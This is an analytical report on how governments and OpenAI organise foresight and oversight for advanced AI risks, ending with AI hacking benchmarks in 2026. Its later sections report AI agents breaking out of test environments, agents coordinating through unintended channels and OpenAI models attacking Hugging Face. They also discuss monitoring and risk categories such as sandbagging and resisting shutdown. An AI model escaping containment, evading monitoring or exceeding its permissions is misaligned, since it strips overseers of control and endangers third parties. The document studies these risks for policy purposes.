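### The Pentagon's AI Futures Steering Committee

Section 1535 of the US defence act for 2026 requires the Pentagon to create a committee to prepare for AI that doesn't exist yet. The committee's tasks include writing a policy for systems "more advanced than any existing" ones, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025). The policy covers artificial general intelligence, which DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* describes as a hypothetical stage at which AI matches or exceeds human cognitive abilities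 at any task.

The committee must study forecasts of AI progress over several time horizons and what America's adversaries could do with advanced AI. It must also consider how such systems would affect military commanders, including whether people could override the systems. It must estimate the money, staff and infrastructure the Pentagon would need.

The deputy secretary of defence and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer, lead the committee. Other members include the second-in-command of each military service. Most foresight bodies have to persuade someone else to follow their advice, but these members could carry out much of their own. They are more likely to be short of time. Basumallik and colleagues note that the act provides no dedicated staff or budget, and warn that busy leaders may send subordinates who lack the authority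 to settle difficult disagreements.

The Pentagon had to establish the committee by 1 April 2026. The committee must meet at least once every three months and report to Congress by 31 January 2027. Even if the Pentagon formed it on time, the committee might meet only three or four times before the report is due.

It is unclear whether the committee has met. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), published six days after the deadline, describes the requirement but does not mention whether the Pentagon had complied. As of 30 June, Basumallik and colleagues had found no public material showing that the committee had been set up or had held a meeting. The law doesn't require the Pentagon to announce either event, so this doesn't prove that it missed the deadline. In March, Senator Jim Banks asked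 for a staff briefing on the Pentagon's plans within 60 days. The Pentagon must publish the unclassified part of the report, which should provide firmer evidence.

The same defence act creates a team to assess AI models that the Pentagon already uses. That team must brief Congress within 30 days of reaching its main milestones, and it continues until the end of 2030. The futures committee does not have to give such briefings, and it ends on 31 December 2027, eleven months after its report is due. The committee could use those months to carry out its recommendations, but the law sets no further deadlines for it. Basumallik and colleagues think Congress will have to keep asking about progress.

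The department's leaders may also have different priorities from the committee. In a January 2026 strategy memo, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "speed wins" and that the risks of moving too slowly outweighed those of imperfect alignment. Committee members who recommended slower adoption would be arguing against their own department's stated policy.

### The International AI Safety Report

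Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report after a summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. About 100 experts write it, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and advised by a panel from some 30 countries, the EU, the United Nations and the OECD. The report summarises research on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how to reduce them. It makes no policy recommendations, which probably helps countries with different policies support it.

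The first full edition came out in January 2025 but covered research only up to early December 2024. Later that month OpenAI announced results from o3, a reasoning model that did far better than earlier models on some of the hardest tests of mathematics, programming and abstract reasoning. Bengio had to add a note saying that the risks might be greater than the main text suggested.

In autumn 2025 the team began publishing shorter "Key Updates" between the annual editions, because it thought one report a year was too few to keep up with AI. The October update covered new abilities and their implications for risk, and the November one covered technical safeguards and risk management. The second full edition followed in February 2026. More frequent updates reduce the chance that officials will rely on old evidence, but they don't shorten the time a government needs to act. A ministry that takes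 two years to change a rule may receive several updates before it finishes.

### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to advise it on the effects of new technology. Congressional committees could request studies, and a board of six senators and six representatives, evenly divided between the parties, oversaw the work. The office published about 750 reports on subjects ranging from acid rain to missile defence. In them, it usually set out several policy options and left the choice to Congress. A major study often took more than a year.

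Republicans won control of both houses in the 1994 elections, promising to cut spending, including Congress's own. They stopped funding the office, which had an annual budget of only about $20 million, and it closed in September 1995. Critics said that its reports came too late for many votes, that other agencies could do the work, and that it leaned towards the Democrats. Supporters thought Congress was giving up its best source of independent technical advice.

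Committees had asked for many of the office's studies, but no step in passing a law depended on its advice, so legislators could close it and continue as before. The Congressional Budget Office has to estimate the cost of nearly every bill that a full committee approves, so legislators who closed it would have to change how they pass laws. That is probably not the only reason it has survived, but it gives even members who dislike its estimates a reason to keep it.

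Congress never repealed the law that created the Office of Technology Assessment, but it provides no money for the office. In 2019 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, expanded its own technology assessments, so an agency with a more secure position now does some of the office's former work.

The AI Futures Steering Committee has a named recipient for its report but no budget of its own. The people who controlled the Office of Technology Assessment's budget stopped supporting the office. A foresight body is safer if it has both a budget and a role in a procedure that someone needs to complete.

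### Whether foresight changes decisions

The evidence that foresight improves decisions is limited, and some of the best comes from companies. *Corporate foresight and its impact on firm performance* (Rohrbeck and Kum, 2018) rated in 2008 how well 83 companies prepared for the future, then compared their results in 2015. The companies whose foresight matched their needs were 33% more profitable than the average. The seven-year gap makes it less likely that profits paid for the foresight, but well-managed companies may be better at both foresight and making money. Profit is also a poor measure of how well a government prevents disasters.

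Some government exercises have predicted a problem accurately without preventing it. From January to August 2019, the US Department of Health and Human Services ran Crimson Contagion, a simulation of a flu pandemic that began in China. A draft report in October described confusion about which agency was in charge, shortages of equipment and a lack of money for the response. Many of these problems remained when Covid-19 reached the United States about three months later.

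Three months was too short to rebuild medical supply chains or get new money from Congress, even for officials who took the warning seriously. The exercise was accurate, but its findings arrived after preparations needed to start. To be useful, a foresight body therefore has to consider how long the recipients of its advice need to prepare, as well as when the risk is expected.

The effects of foresight can also be hard to judge. Officials may drop a bad plan after reading a report and never mention it, or cite a report in support of a decision they had already made. The Commission's review of the AI Act illustrates the second problem, because it recommended attention to a gap legislators were already addressing. A better test would be to record officials' plans before they receive advice and compare them with what they later decide and spend.

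### The three kinds of work compared

The delays in this table come from the cases above and are not typical figures for all institutions.

| | Operational compliance | Strategic regulation | Foresight |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it needs | A rule in force, a report or complaint, and staff who can investigate | Political agreement, legal authority and, often, technical standards | A question, evidence, funding and someone to receive the advice |
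| What it produces | Investigations, orders, fines and incident records | Laws, bans, thresholds and new powers | Forecasts, scenarios, warnings and policy options |
| How long it takes | Days for a first report and response; longer to prove a breach | Eight months for the Omnibus; over three years for the AI Act's text and up to four more before all its rules apply | Months for a short update; a year or more for a major study |
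| What it can miss or fail to handle | Harms outside the rules, exempt systems and incidents that companies don't report | Harms that arrive during negotiations or before standards are ready | Decisions that nobody has to make, and advice that arrives too late to use |

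## Britain's separate assessments of acute and chronic risks

The British government divides national risks between two published assessments. Its National Risk Register covers acute risks, which are discrete events that need an emergency response, such as floods and terrorist attacks. Its Chronic Risks Analysis covers continuous, long-term challenges that erode the economy, security or way of life, such as climate change. Officials classify AI as a chronic risk, but in October 2026 they were also preparing for sudden emergencies involving AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks with little human supervision.

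### How the register scores a risk

The register is the public version of a classified document, the National Security Risk Assessment. Each risk has an owner, usually a government department, which prepares a "reasonable worst-case scenario" with the help of experts. This scenario is the worst version of the event once highly unlikely variations are excluded.

In the 2023 pandemic scenario, half the population falls ill, and of those people, 4% need hospital treatment and 2.5% die. *Climate change dropped from government risk register* (Owen, 2023) puts the totals at about 1.34 million hospital patients and up to 840,000 deaths. *Response to the National Risk Register 2023* (2023), by the British think tank the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), traces the percentages to a 2011 plan for pandemic flu. CLTR thought the figures looked too low and wanted the government to consider what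 was possible as well as what had happened before.

The owner then scores the scenario's likelihood and impact, each from 1 to 5. The impact score combines seven kinds of harm, including harm to people, disruption of essential services and damage to the economy. The table gives the likelihood scale and two of the impact measures from the UK Government's *National Risk Register* (2023).

| Score | Likelihood | Deaths | Economic cost |
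|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.2% | 1–8 | Millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 9–40 | Tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | 41–200 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | 201–1,000 | Billions |
| 5 | Above 25% | More than 1,000 | Tens of billions |

Likelihood is the chance that the scenario happens at least once within a set period. The period is two years for malicious risks, such as terrorism and cyberattacks, and five years for accidents and natural hazards. The UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) explains that malicious threats can change much more quickly.

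The government plots both kinds of risk on one chart so that people can compare them, but assessing them over different periods distorts the comparison. For example, a cyberattack with a 3% chance over two years scores 3. At the same yearly rate, it would have about a 7% chance over five years. An accident with a 7% chance over five years scores 4, so it looks more likely than the cyberattack even though their yearly chances are about the same.

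### The House of Lords inquiry

The House of Lords Risk Assessment and Risk Planning Committee's *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021) criticised an earlier version of this system, which looked only two years ahead. The committee took oral evidence from 85 witnesses and read a restricted version of the classified assessment. It concluded that the assessment was biased against unlikely but very damaging events and failed to account for long-term risks or for how one disaster can set off others.

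Its introduction contrasts the death toll from Covid-19 with an earlier government projection of 100 deaths from a new infectious disease. The government had ranked a pandemic among its highest-priority risks for a decade, but its scenario for a new disease was far too mild and the country was still unprepared.

The scoring scale can create a bias against unlikely disasters. Suppose one disaster has a 0.1% chance of killing 840,000 people and another has a 20% chance of killing 1,500. Multiplying chance by deaths gives 840 expected deaths for the first and 300 for the second. Both get the top score for deaths, because the scale stops at "more than 1,000". But the first scores only 1 for likelihood and the second scores 4, so an official comparing the scores would probably give the second priority. This matters for AI because some catastrophes that experts fear would kill far more than 1,000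 people.

The committee wanted the government to rely less on forecasting separate events and more on general resilience, the ability to cope with many kinds of shock. It also proposed an independent Office for Preparedness and Resilience, led by a chief risk officer, to audit the government's preparations.

In the Cabinet Office's *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2022), ministers accepted many of the report's recommendations and said they agreed with its spirit. They defended using a single method for malicious and non-malicious risks. They promised to consider the new office, but warned that changes could unintentionally make the people already responsible for managing risks less accountable.

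The House of Lords debated the report in January 2023, as recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report) Debate* (2023). One committee member complained that "we have rarely been thinking beyond a two-year timeframe". When another member, Lord Clement-Jones, asked whether the government would look beyond five years, the minister, Baroness Neville-Rolfe, agreed that its main focus was the next five years. She added that extreme risks were "not necessarily going to arrive tomorrow".

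A five-year scale is clearly better than a two-year one, but it can still be shorter than the time an institution needs to act, as the EU AI Act's high-risk rules show. A danger expected in the seventh year would score low even if legislators needed to start work on it immediately.

### Why chronic risks left the register in 2023

The government's next register, published in August 2023, contained 89 risks, up from 38 in 2020, because officials had declassified much more of the underlying assessment. They also lengthened the period for non-malicious risks from two years to five, which CLTR welcomed, and removed chronic risks.

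The UK Government said it removed chronic risks mainly to make the register easier to use. The register is for people who plan for emergencies, such as local officials and businesses that run essential services. The government said chronic risks usually call for changes in policy or operations instead of an emergency response, and promised a separate process for assessing them. The distinction is reasonable, because a city can't rehearse for the gradual loss of effective antibiotics the way it can rehearse a flood evacuation.

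The 2023 edition still contained short descriptions of climate change, antibiotic resistance, organised crime and AI, but gave them no scores. It described AI as having implications "spanning chronic and acute risks", but its two examples, more misinformation and weaker economic competitiveness, would usually develop gradually.

CLTR objected that AI was missing from the acute risks and pointed out that AI could make accidents and cyberattacks worse. It also wanted the register to name the department or team responsible for each risk and to show how several disasters could combine. For chronic risks, it recommended looking 15 to 25 years ahead.

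The government took almost two years to publish the replacement. Until then, readers had no full public assessment of the risks removed from the register.

### The Chronic Risks Analysis

The UK Government published its *Chronic Risks Analysis* in July 2025. It lists 26 risks in seven groups: security, technology, geopolitics, the environment, society, biosecurity and the economy. One of them, the effects of end-to-end encryption, has no published assessment because the government was still reviewing it.

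The Cabinet Office and the Government Office for Science decided that ordinary probability and impact scores worked less well for systemic, enduring problems, so they used a three-stage method. First, they gathered evidence on each risk's current state and asked experts to challenge it. They then explored how the risk might develop, using existing government scenarios or new ones written in workshops. Finally, they mapped how chronic and acute risks could affect each other.

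The analysis includes a similar exercise for other organisations. A group picks several chronic risks and writes a scenario that combines them. In one example, criminals use AI to design more damaging ransomware, which locks victims' files until they pay. Firms try to hire more security staff but can't find enough skilled people. The group then works out the consequences two to three, three to five, and five to twenty years ahead.

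This method avoids false precision and can reveal connections that a score would hide. But a minister with limited money can't use it to determine which of the 26 risks is most likely to cause severe harm, and it doesn't give a risk horizon that officials could compare with their lead time.

The AI entry concentrates on frontier models. It separates "short-term trajectories" from "longer-term uncertainties", without giving years for either:

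| Short-term trajectories | Longer-term uncertainties |
|---|---|
| AI-enabled disinformation could increase mistrust of government, the media and technology companies, especially among people who lose their jobs | AI could cause unemployment and reduce training opportunities, though it could also create jobs and make some existing ones easier to enter |
| Easier access to AI, particularly open-source models, could help less skilled attackers | An AI arms race could make it harder for countries to agree on how to manage misuse |

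Neither column includes people losing control of an AI system. Elsewhere, the entry says that AI could develop faster than safety measures, and its map of connections links AI to cyberattacks and biological weapons.

The government describes the whole analysis as a "snapshot in time" and plans a new one before the current Parliament ends, which could be as late as 2029. That interval may suit slow changes such as an ageing population, but it is long for AI. According to the analysis, the computing power used to train AI models doubles every three to four months. Even if it doubled every four months, it would grow about 4,000-fold in four years. The doubling rate comes from a 2023 report and may not last, but growth that fast could soon make the AI entry outdated.

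### What changed in 2026

The government updates the register more often, with new editions in 2025 and 2026. The July 2026 edition contains 87 separate risks and 8 linked scenarios. The Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* (2026) reports seven new risks, including interference in democracy and cyberattacks on data infrastructure, water infrastructure and police systems. The government removed the risk of disruption to Russian gas supplies because Britain had become less dependent on them.

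Another new entry, "digital resilience failure", follows a worldwide computer outage in July 2024. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* reports that the government puts the likelihood of such a failure at 1% to more than 25% and its impact at moderate to catastrophic, ranges that cover three of the five scores on each scale. The estimate for the attack on data infrastructure is narrower, at a 5–25% chance, with up to 200 deaths and a cost of hundreds of millions of pounds.

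The Cabinet Office linked the new cyberattack entries to rapid advances in AI. The guide to the register explains that AI can automate attacks, make them faster and reduce the skill attackers need. Both documents describe AI as making other risks worse, and neither mentions an entry for an emergency caused by AI itself. The guide still classifies "the evolving impact of artificial intelligence" as chronic.

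However, risk owners must now provide evidence of how chronic risks interact with acute events and make them worse whenever the government updates the register or the classified assessment. For example, the department responsible for the risk of a cyberattack on water supplies has to consider whether AI makes an attack more likely or harder to contain. If the evidence supports a higher score, a change in AI can affect emergency planning before the next Chronic Risks Analysis.

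This partly answers the House of Lords committee's complaint about connections between risks, and CLTR's complaint that the acute entries ignored AI. It doesn't change the two-year and five-year periods or extend the top of the impact scale.

### Sudden emergencies caused by AI

"Acute" and "chronic" describe the form a risk takes, which is a separate matter from its date. The government acknowledged this in 2023, when it wrote that chronic risks develop over a longer period "generally, but not always". AI can produce all four combinations, as these illustrative examples show:

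| | Expected soon | Expected later |
|---|---|---|
| Acute | Criminals use AI to shut down a water company | AI agents far more capable than today's escape control and disable several essential services |
| Chronic | AI-written disinformation reduces trust | Automation gradually shrinks the tax base |

The top-right example fits neither assessment well. It would be a sudden emergency, so the futures workshops used for chronic risks wouldn't produce the scenario, scores and response plan that emergency services need. But the register may not cover it, because officials classify AI as a chronic risk. The new duty on risk owners doesn't solve this, since it applies only to events that already have an entry and an owner.

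The British government does study such events elsewhere. In February 2026 Dan Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister, answered a written question about whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. He made no commitment to add them, but replied that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had its own AI risk register, which included them (Jarvis, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). A specialist department may understand these scenarios better than a general emergency planner. However, his answer gave no likelihood or impact for them, so it cannot be used to compare them with a pandemic or a power cut.

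That summer, AI developers and Britain's AI Security Institute reported incidents in which AI agents went beyond their instructions. In *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), the minister for AI described one agent that used an unknown software flaw to break out of an isolated test environment. In another case, hundreds of agents coordinated over several days through channels their operators had not intended.

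All the incidents arose in testing or development, some with safeguards deliberately reduced. Narayan said existing security practices and thorough monitoring would almost certainly have prevented them. The incidents are therefore weak evidence that a national emergency is close, but better evidence of the form one might take, because each was a discrete event that people had to detect and stop.

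The government has started to prepare for larger AI incidents. Narayan announced £115 million for two programmes, one on AI and biosecurity and one to build the capacity to respond to incidents involving AI agents. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) warned in October that a major incident of this kind could develop faster and spread more widely than the incidents governments are designed to handle. Officials are building an emergency response to a risk that their main public assessments treat as chronic.

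One defence of the present system is that AI does not need a separate entry. The government keeps stockpiles and expert teams that can deal with consequences that many disasters share. If the water supply fails, for example, people need bottled water whether the cause is a burst pipe, a criminal or an AI agent. This approach is close to the general resilience that the House of Lords committee recommended.

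That argument is strong for a single failure, but weaker if AI agents disrupt water, power and communications together, or keep attacking while engineers try to restore them. Emergency teams would then need to know how to find and stop the agents as well as help the public. The October warning described new expertise as necessary, which suggests that the government accepts this.

Adding loss of control to the register would give the risk an owner and a scenario, but officials would find it difficult to score. They assess malicious risks by weighing attackers' intentions and abilities against their targets' weaknesses, and accidents by using data, models and expert analysis. An AI agent that escapes while trying to finish an ordinary task has no human attacker, so officials might treat the escape as an accident and assess it over five years. But AI changes quickly, and rapid change is the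 government's reason for assessing malicious threats over only two years.

In its 2023 response, CLTR suggested that officials assess the country's vulnerability to acute risks as well as their likelihood, including how well existing protections work and how quickly an event could develop. A hospital, for example, can test how long it takes to disconnect its computers and continue treating patients, even if people disagree about when AI agents might attack it.

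## OpenAI's division of safety work by how advanced the models are

In December 2023, OpenAI divided much of its safety work among three teams according to how advanced the models were. Safety Systems dealt with misuse of current models and products, Preparedness studied the dangers of frontier models, and Superalignment worked on controlling superintelligent AI, which OpenAI hoped was further off. By August 2026, OpenAI had closed Superalignment, merged its safety and research organisations, and divided the work on severe risks by subject.

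### The three teams of December 2023

The teams needed different methods because they had different evidence. Safety Systems could see how people misused ChatGPT and adjust its protections. Nobody had yet misused an unreleased model, so Preparedness had to test the model's capabilities. OpenAI assigned Preparedness to examine the limits of frontier models, run evaluations and write up the results, according to a plan Mowshowitz quotes in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*.

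OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in July 2023 to work out how people could supervise AI systems cleverer than themselves, a problem that did not exist yet. Developers train models partly by having people judge their answers, which stops working if the people can't tell good answers from bad ones. The company gave the team four years to solve the problem and promised it 20% of the computing power it had already secured. In one experiment, the team had a model at the level of GPT-2 supervise the much stronger GPT-4, as a stand-in for people supervising a more capable system. On language tasks, GPT-4 performed between the levels of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, better than its supervisor but well below its own ability. Researchers can therefore start studying a future problem with current models, although a small model's mistakes may differ from a person's.

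OpenAI described the teams as connected, and their jobs imply what each would pass on. Superalignment's methods would move into ordinary training as models improved. Preparedness would tell Safety Systems which dangerous abilities the next product had, and Safety Systems would report back on how people misused it. But the division depended on staff recognising when a risk had moved from one team's work to another's. OpenAI's published 2023 rules included no trigger for that handover, though they did limit when the company could release or develop a model. It could release a model only if its risk was "medium" or lower after safeguards, and could develop it further only if the risk was "high" or lower.

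### Closures and mergers, 2024–2026

Superalignment lasted less than a year. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI moved the remaining researchers into other teams. The company said this would integrate their work more deeply into its research, but Leike wrote that his team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". *Fortune* reported that month, citing unnamed sources, that the team never received the 20% of computing power OpenAI had promised it.

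In October 2024 OpenAI also broke up AGI Readiness, a team that advised on whether the company and the world were prepared for artificial general intelligence. Its leader, Miles Brundage, was leaving to do independent research with more freedom to publish. He wrote that no leading laboratory, including OpenAI, was ready, and neither was the world. The team's economists joined the company's chief economist, and other members moved elsewhere.

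A month earlier, OpenAI had created a small Mission Alignment team under Joshua Achiam to help staff and the public understand its aim of making advanced AI benefit everyone. It closed the team in February 2026 and called the closure a routine reorganisation. Achiam became "chief futurist", a role studying how AI might change the world.

The next change also affected work on current models. In July 2026 Johannes Heidecke, who led Safety Systems, told staff he was leaving. *OpenAI安全系统负责人据悉将离职* (界面新闻, 2026), a Chinese news report, describes a memo in which Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told the safety teams that they would report to a research vice-president. The aim was to bring safety and research together. *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* (Chen, 2026) also reports that one executive would run both. According to *Un départ stratégique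 secoue l’équipe sécurité d’OpenAI* (24matins, 2026), safety work would now begin earlier in a model's development. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, saw the merger as the latest of many departures and closures.

### The dispute over Preparedness

In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, weeks after OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, summarised the report for The Next Web, a technology news site. Senior staff in existing teams had taken over the work, with different people responsible for biological and cyber risks. No one appeared to have lost their job, and OpenAI described the change as streamlining before it sold shares to the public.

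OpenAI disputed this. A spokesperson told The Next Web, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and said that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Next Web added the denial to its article and admitted that it should have asked for comment before publishing, but noted that the *Financial Times* had not withdrawn its report.

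Both accounts describe work divided by subject, so they disagree mainly about whether the people doing it still form a team. Constantin wrote that no single team now had an overview of the work. By OpenAI's account, Jain would be able to see all of it. An overview matters because the risks can combine. OpenAI has warned that a model good at both hacking and acting alone could get around the company's monitoring, and so weaken the company's ability to track every other risk.

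OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a May 2026 document on how the company complies with AI laws, lists a Head of Safety Systems and a Head of Preparedness among those who can propose changes to it. The spokesperson's August statement mentions neither post, so job titles don't settle the matter. Better evidence would be whether the subject leaders share staff and a budget, and whether anyone has the job of testing for combinations of risks.

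### Tracked and Research Categories

Preparedness had been responsible for the technical work behind OpenAI's rules on severe risks. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version of those rules, counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. It divides the abilities that could lead to such harm into two lists.

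| | Tracked Categories | Research Categories |
|---|---|---|
| Abilities | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | Acting alone over long periods; sandbagging (performing differently in tests than in real use); surviving and copying itself; undermining safeguards; nuclear and radiological |
| Why they are listed | They meet all five criteria below | They could contribute to severe harm but do not meet all the criteria |
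| What OpenAI must do | Test for them before each covered release and have safeguards ready when a model crosses a threshold | Study how the harm could happen, develop better tests and publish summaries where feasible |

For OpenAI to track an ability, the risk must be:

- plausible, with an identifiable route from the ability to severe harm
- measurable, with tests that closely follow the potential for harm
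- severe, under the definition above
- net new, meaning that people could not cause the same harm, on the same scale or at the same cost, with the tools of 2021
- instantaneous or irremediable, meaning that people feel the harm at once or have no feasible way to repair it.

None of the criteria refers to an expected date. The last criterion resembles Britain's separation of acute from chronic risks, because it excludes harm that builds slowly and can be repaired, however large the total. Under the measurability criterion, even a risk expected soon can stay on the research list because nobody knows how to test for it.

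Tracked Categories have two thresholds. At "High", a model significantly increases an existing danger, for example by giving someone with basic training meaningful help in making a known biological weapon. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before releasing such a model. At "Critical", a model creates a new kind of danger, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place during development. Until it has specified adequate safeguards for that level, it must halt further development.

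The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, reviews the test results and safeguards and makes recommendations, which OpenAI's leaders can accept or reject. A board committee oversees those decisions. The procedure could therefore continue without a separate Preparedness team, as long as someone still did the testing.

OpenAI's thresholds for AI self-improvement, High and Critical, leave time to prepare. A model is High if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant would have in 2024. One definition of Critical is AI progress at five times the 2024 pace for several months. OpenAI wants significant progress on safety research and security by the High threshold, because it expects that starting at Critical would be too late. It also begins work on safeguards when a model looks likely to cross a threshold, without waiting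 for a formal decision.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, objected that the High threshold for hacking was vague. That threshold depends on AI automating attacks, but AI might make human hackers far more effective before it automates anything. The critique also said the framework did not make clear how sure OpenAI had to be that its protections against misuse worked. The framework lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection, provided that overall risk does not meaningfully increase. OpenAI must also announce the change and remain more protective than the rival.

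### How a risk changes lists

OpenAI periodically reviews the Research Categories. The Safety Advisory Group receives the results and considers whether there is enough evidence to recommend a change. If an AI can survive, copy itself and resist shutdown, OpenAI's listed response is to make that ability a Tracked Category. But OpenAI sets no deadline for the reviews and no test score that would trigger the move.

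In its 2025 revision, OpenAI split an older category, "model autonomy", into parts. It kept self-improvement on the tracked list because it considered the danger distinct and had separate tests for it. It put the other parts on the research list until it better understood how they could cause harm. It also put nuclear risks on the research list, because nobody can fully study weapons development without classified information. OpenAI based that decision on what it could measure and did not suggest that the danger had become more distant.

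OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework, saying that it did not fit the definition of severe harm and that many of the solutions lay with society as a whole. It continued to restrict political manipulation under other policies. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this unconvincing because the need for a wider response doesn't remove the developer's responsibility. The first version's Critical threshold had described content able to persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests. An AI that persuasive could plausibly cause severe harm, so it would have been reasonable to at least put persuasion on the research list.

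OpenAI returned to harmful manipulation in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice, and which also covers loss of control. The framework counts much smaller disasters too, with a threshold close to SB 53's. Legal duties can therefore bring a risk into a company's compliance work even when the company's own criteria leave it out. But OpenAI described its method for assessing manipulation as at an early stage, so including the risk did not mean that it had a good test for it.

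OpenAI was also slower to revise its rules than it had planned. In 2025 it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. On 7 August 2026, with the 2025 thresholds still in use, it decided that its next model, Astra, might have reached that level in hacking. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) called for an approach broader than the existing framework. OpenAI had gathered more evidence by 1 September, when its *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating. On 28 September it was still writing a framework for its new training practices, according to OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*.

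### Crowded out or absorbed

One explanation for the reorganisations is that teams working on distant risks lose staff and computing power to current products, because a team like Superalignment may have nothing to show for years while a product team has customers and launch dates. Leike's account and *Fortune*'s report support this explanation for 2024. OpenAI closed the team in May 2024, before superintelligence had arrived, so the reason can't be that the team's subject had become a present problem. Moving the researchers closer to products could still have helped, but it doesn't explain why they reportedly failed to get computing power beforehand.

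Another explanation is that a separate team becomes redundant once its risk is present. If a model can attack other companies while OpenAI is still training it, a test just before release comes too late, so safety staff need to be involved in the training. This explanation fits the events of 2026 better. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack and put its largest planned run on hold. For models at least as capable as Sol, it also extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and evaluations that involve tools. If the monitoring finds a likely serious breach, the safety, security and research teams all receive an alert and must pause the activity unless they can rule out a real problem within 30 minutes.

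OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, called this "a fifth of the machine", but the percentage doesn't apply to all of OpenAI's computing power. It also isn't comparable with the 20% promised to Superalignment, which was for research. Still, a company that cared only about products would be unlikely to willingly devote this much computing power to monitoring and accept such delays.

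However, the spending may have been a response to the attack rather than a result of the July merger. OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The merger was at most weeks old, so the failure is weak evidence about whether the new structure works, but it shows why someone has to look for abilities that developers don't already expect.

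Absorbing a team also leaves a gap if nobody takes on the next distant risk. The spokesperson named subject leaders for the three Tracked Categories but not for the five Research Categories. The Research Categories may have leaders too, since the statement was a short reply to a news report. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, groups safeguards by whether a model is in research, internal use or public release. That suits models OpenAI is already building, but someone still has to study abilities that no model has yet.

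Personal decisions complicate both explanations. Superalignment and AGI Readiness closed as their leaders left, and Sutskever had taken part in the board's failed attempt to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. OpenAI may have reorganised partly because it had lost the people it had built the teams around.

Internal records could separate the explanations better than announcements can:

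| Evidence | If products took the resources | If safety work moved into development |
|---|---|---|
| Staff and computing power for the same research, before and after a closure | Both fall while product work grows | Both hold steady or rise under another manager |
| What former team members work on a year later | Mostly product features and launch deadlines | The same risks, with access to models earlier in training |
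| When safety tests begin | Still shortly before release | Earlier in training |
| Disagreements over a launch or training run | Safety staff lose their power to delay it | Safety staff can still delay it, and sometimes do |
| Work on the Research Categories | Reviews stop or have no one in charge | Reviews continue and lead to new tests or changes to the lists |

The records would need to cover several years, because a surge in spending after the Hugging Face attack could hide an earlier decline. They should also separate research on future models from monitoring of current ones. Otherwise, spending on monitoring could raise the total even if OpenAI had stopped studying the risks from future models.

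## AI hacking ability in 2026 and the bodies that had to respond

AI-assisted hacking became a serious problem sooner than British officials had thought likely. Between April and December 2026, AI models went from taking over a small, weakly defended test network to taking over one with much stronger security. Cyber agencies, AI companies, financial authorities and lawmakers reacted, mostly with powers they already had.

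### What British officials expected

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the electronic intelligence agency GCHQ, advises Britain on computer security. In January 2024 it published *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, a forecast for the next two years. The NCSC expected AI to help attackers mainly with tricking people into giving up passwords and sorting through stolen data. It thought more advanced uses were unlikely before 2025, and it expected little or no help with "lateral movement", or spreading through a network after breaking in. The forecast assumed no major breakthrough in AI, which the NCSC wanted to keep under review.

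The NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* followed in May 2025. It judged that fully automated, advanced attacks were "unlikely to 2027" and that skilled people would still have to take part. British intelligence analysts use "unlikely" to mean a chance of roughly 25–35%. The time between the announcement of a software flaw and the first attacks on it had already shrunk to days, and the NCSC expected AI to shorten it further. It predicted a divide between organisations that kept up with AI and a large number that did not, and warned that "technical surprise is likely".

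Tech Monitor reported that a senior minister, Pat McFadden, presented the declassified assessment at the NCSC's annual conference, so the warning had reached the top of government. But an official who planned only for the most likely outcome would have expected people to remain in charge of advanced attacks until at least 2027.

### The AI Security Institute's test networks

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body in Britain's technology department, tests models on simulated computer networks. One network, The Last Ones, imitates a small company with weak defences. A full takeover takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It averaged 22 steps, and the next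 best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Two years earlier, the best models could barely manage hacking exercises for beginners.

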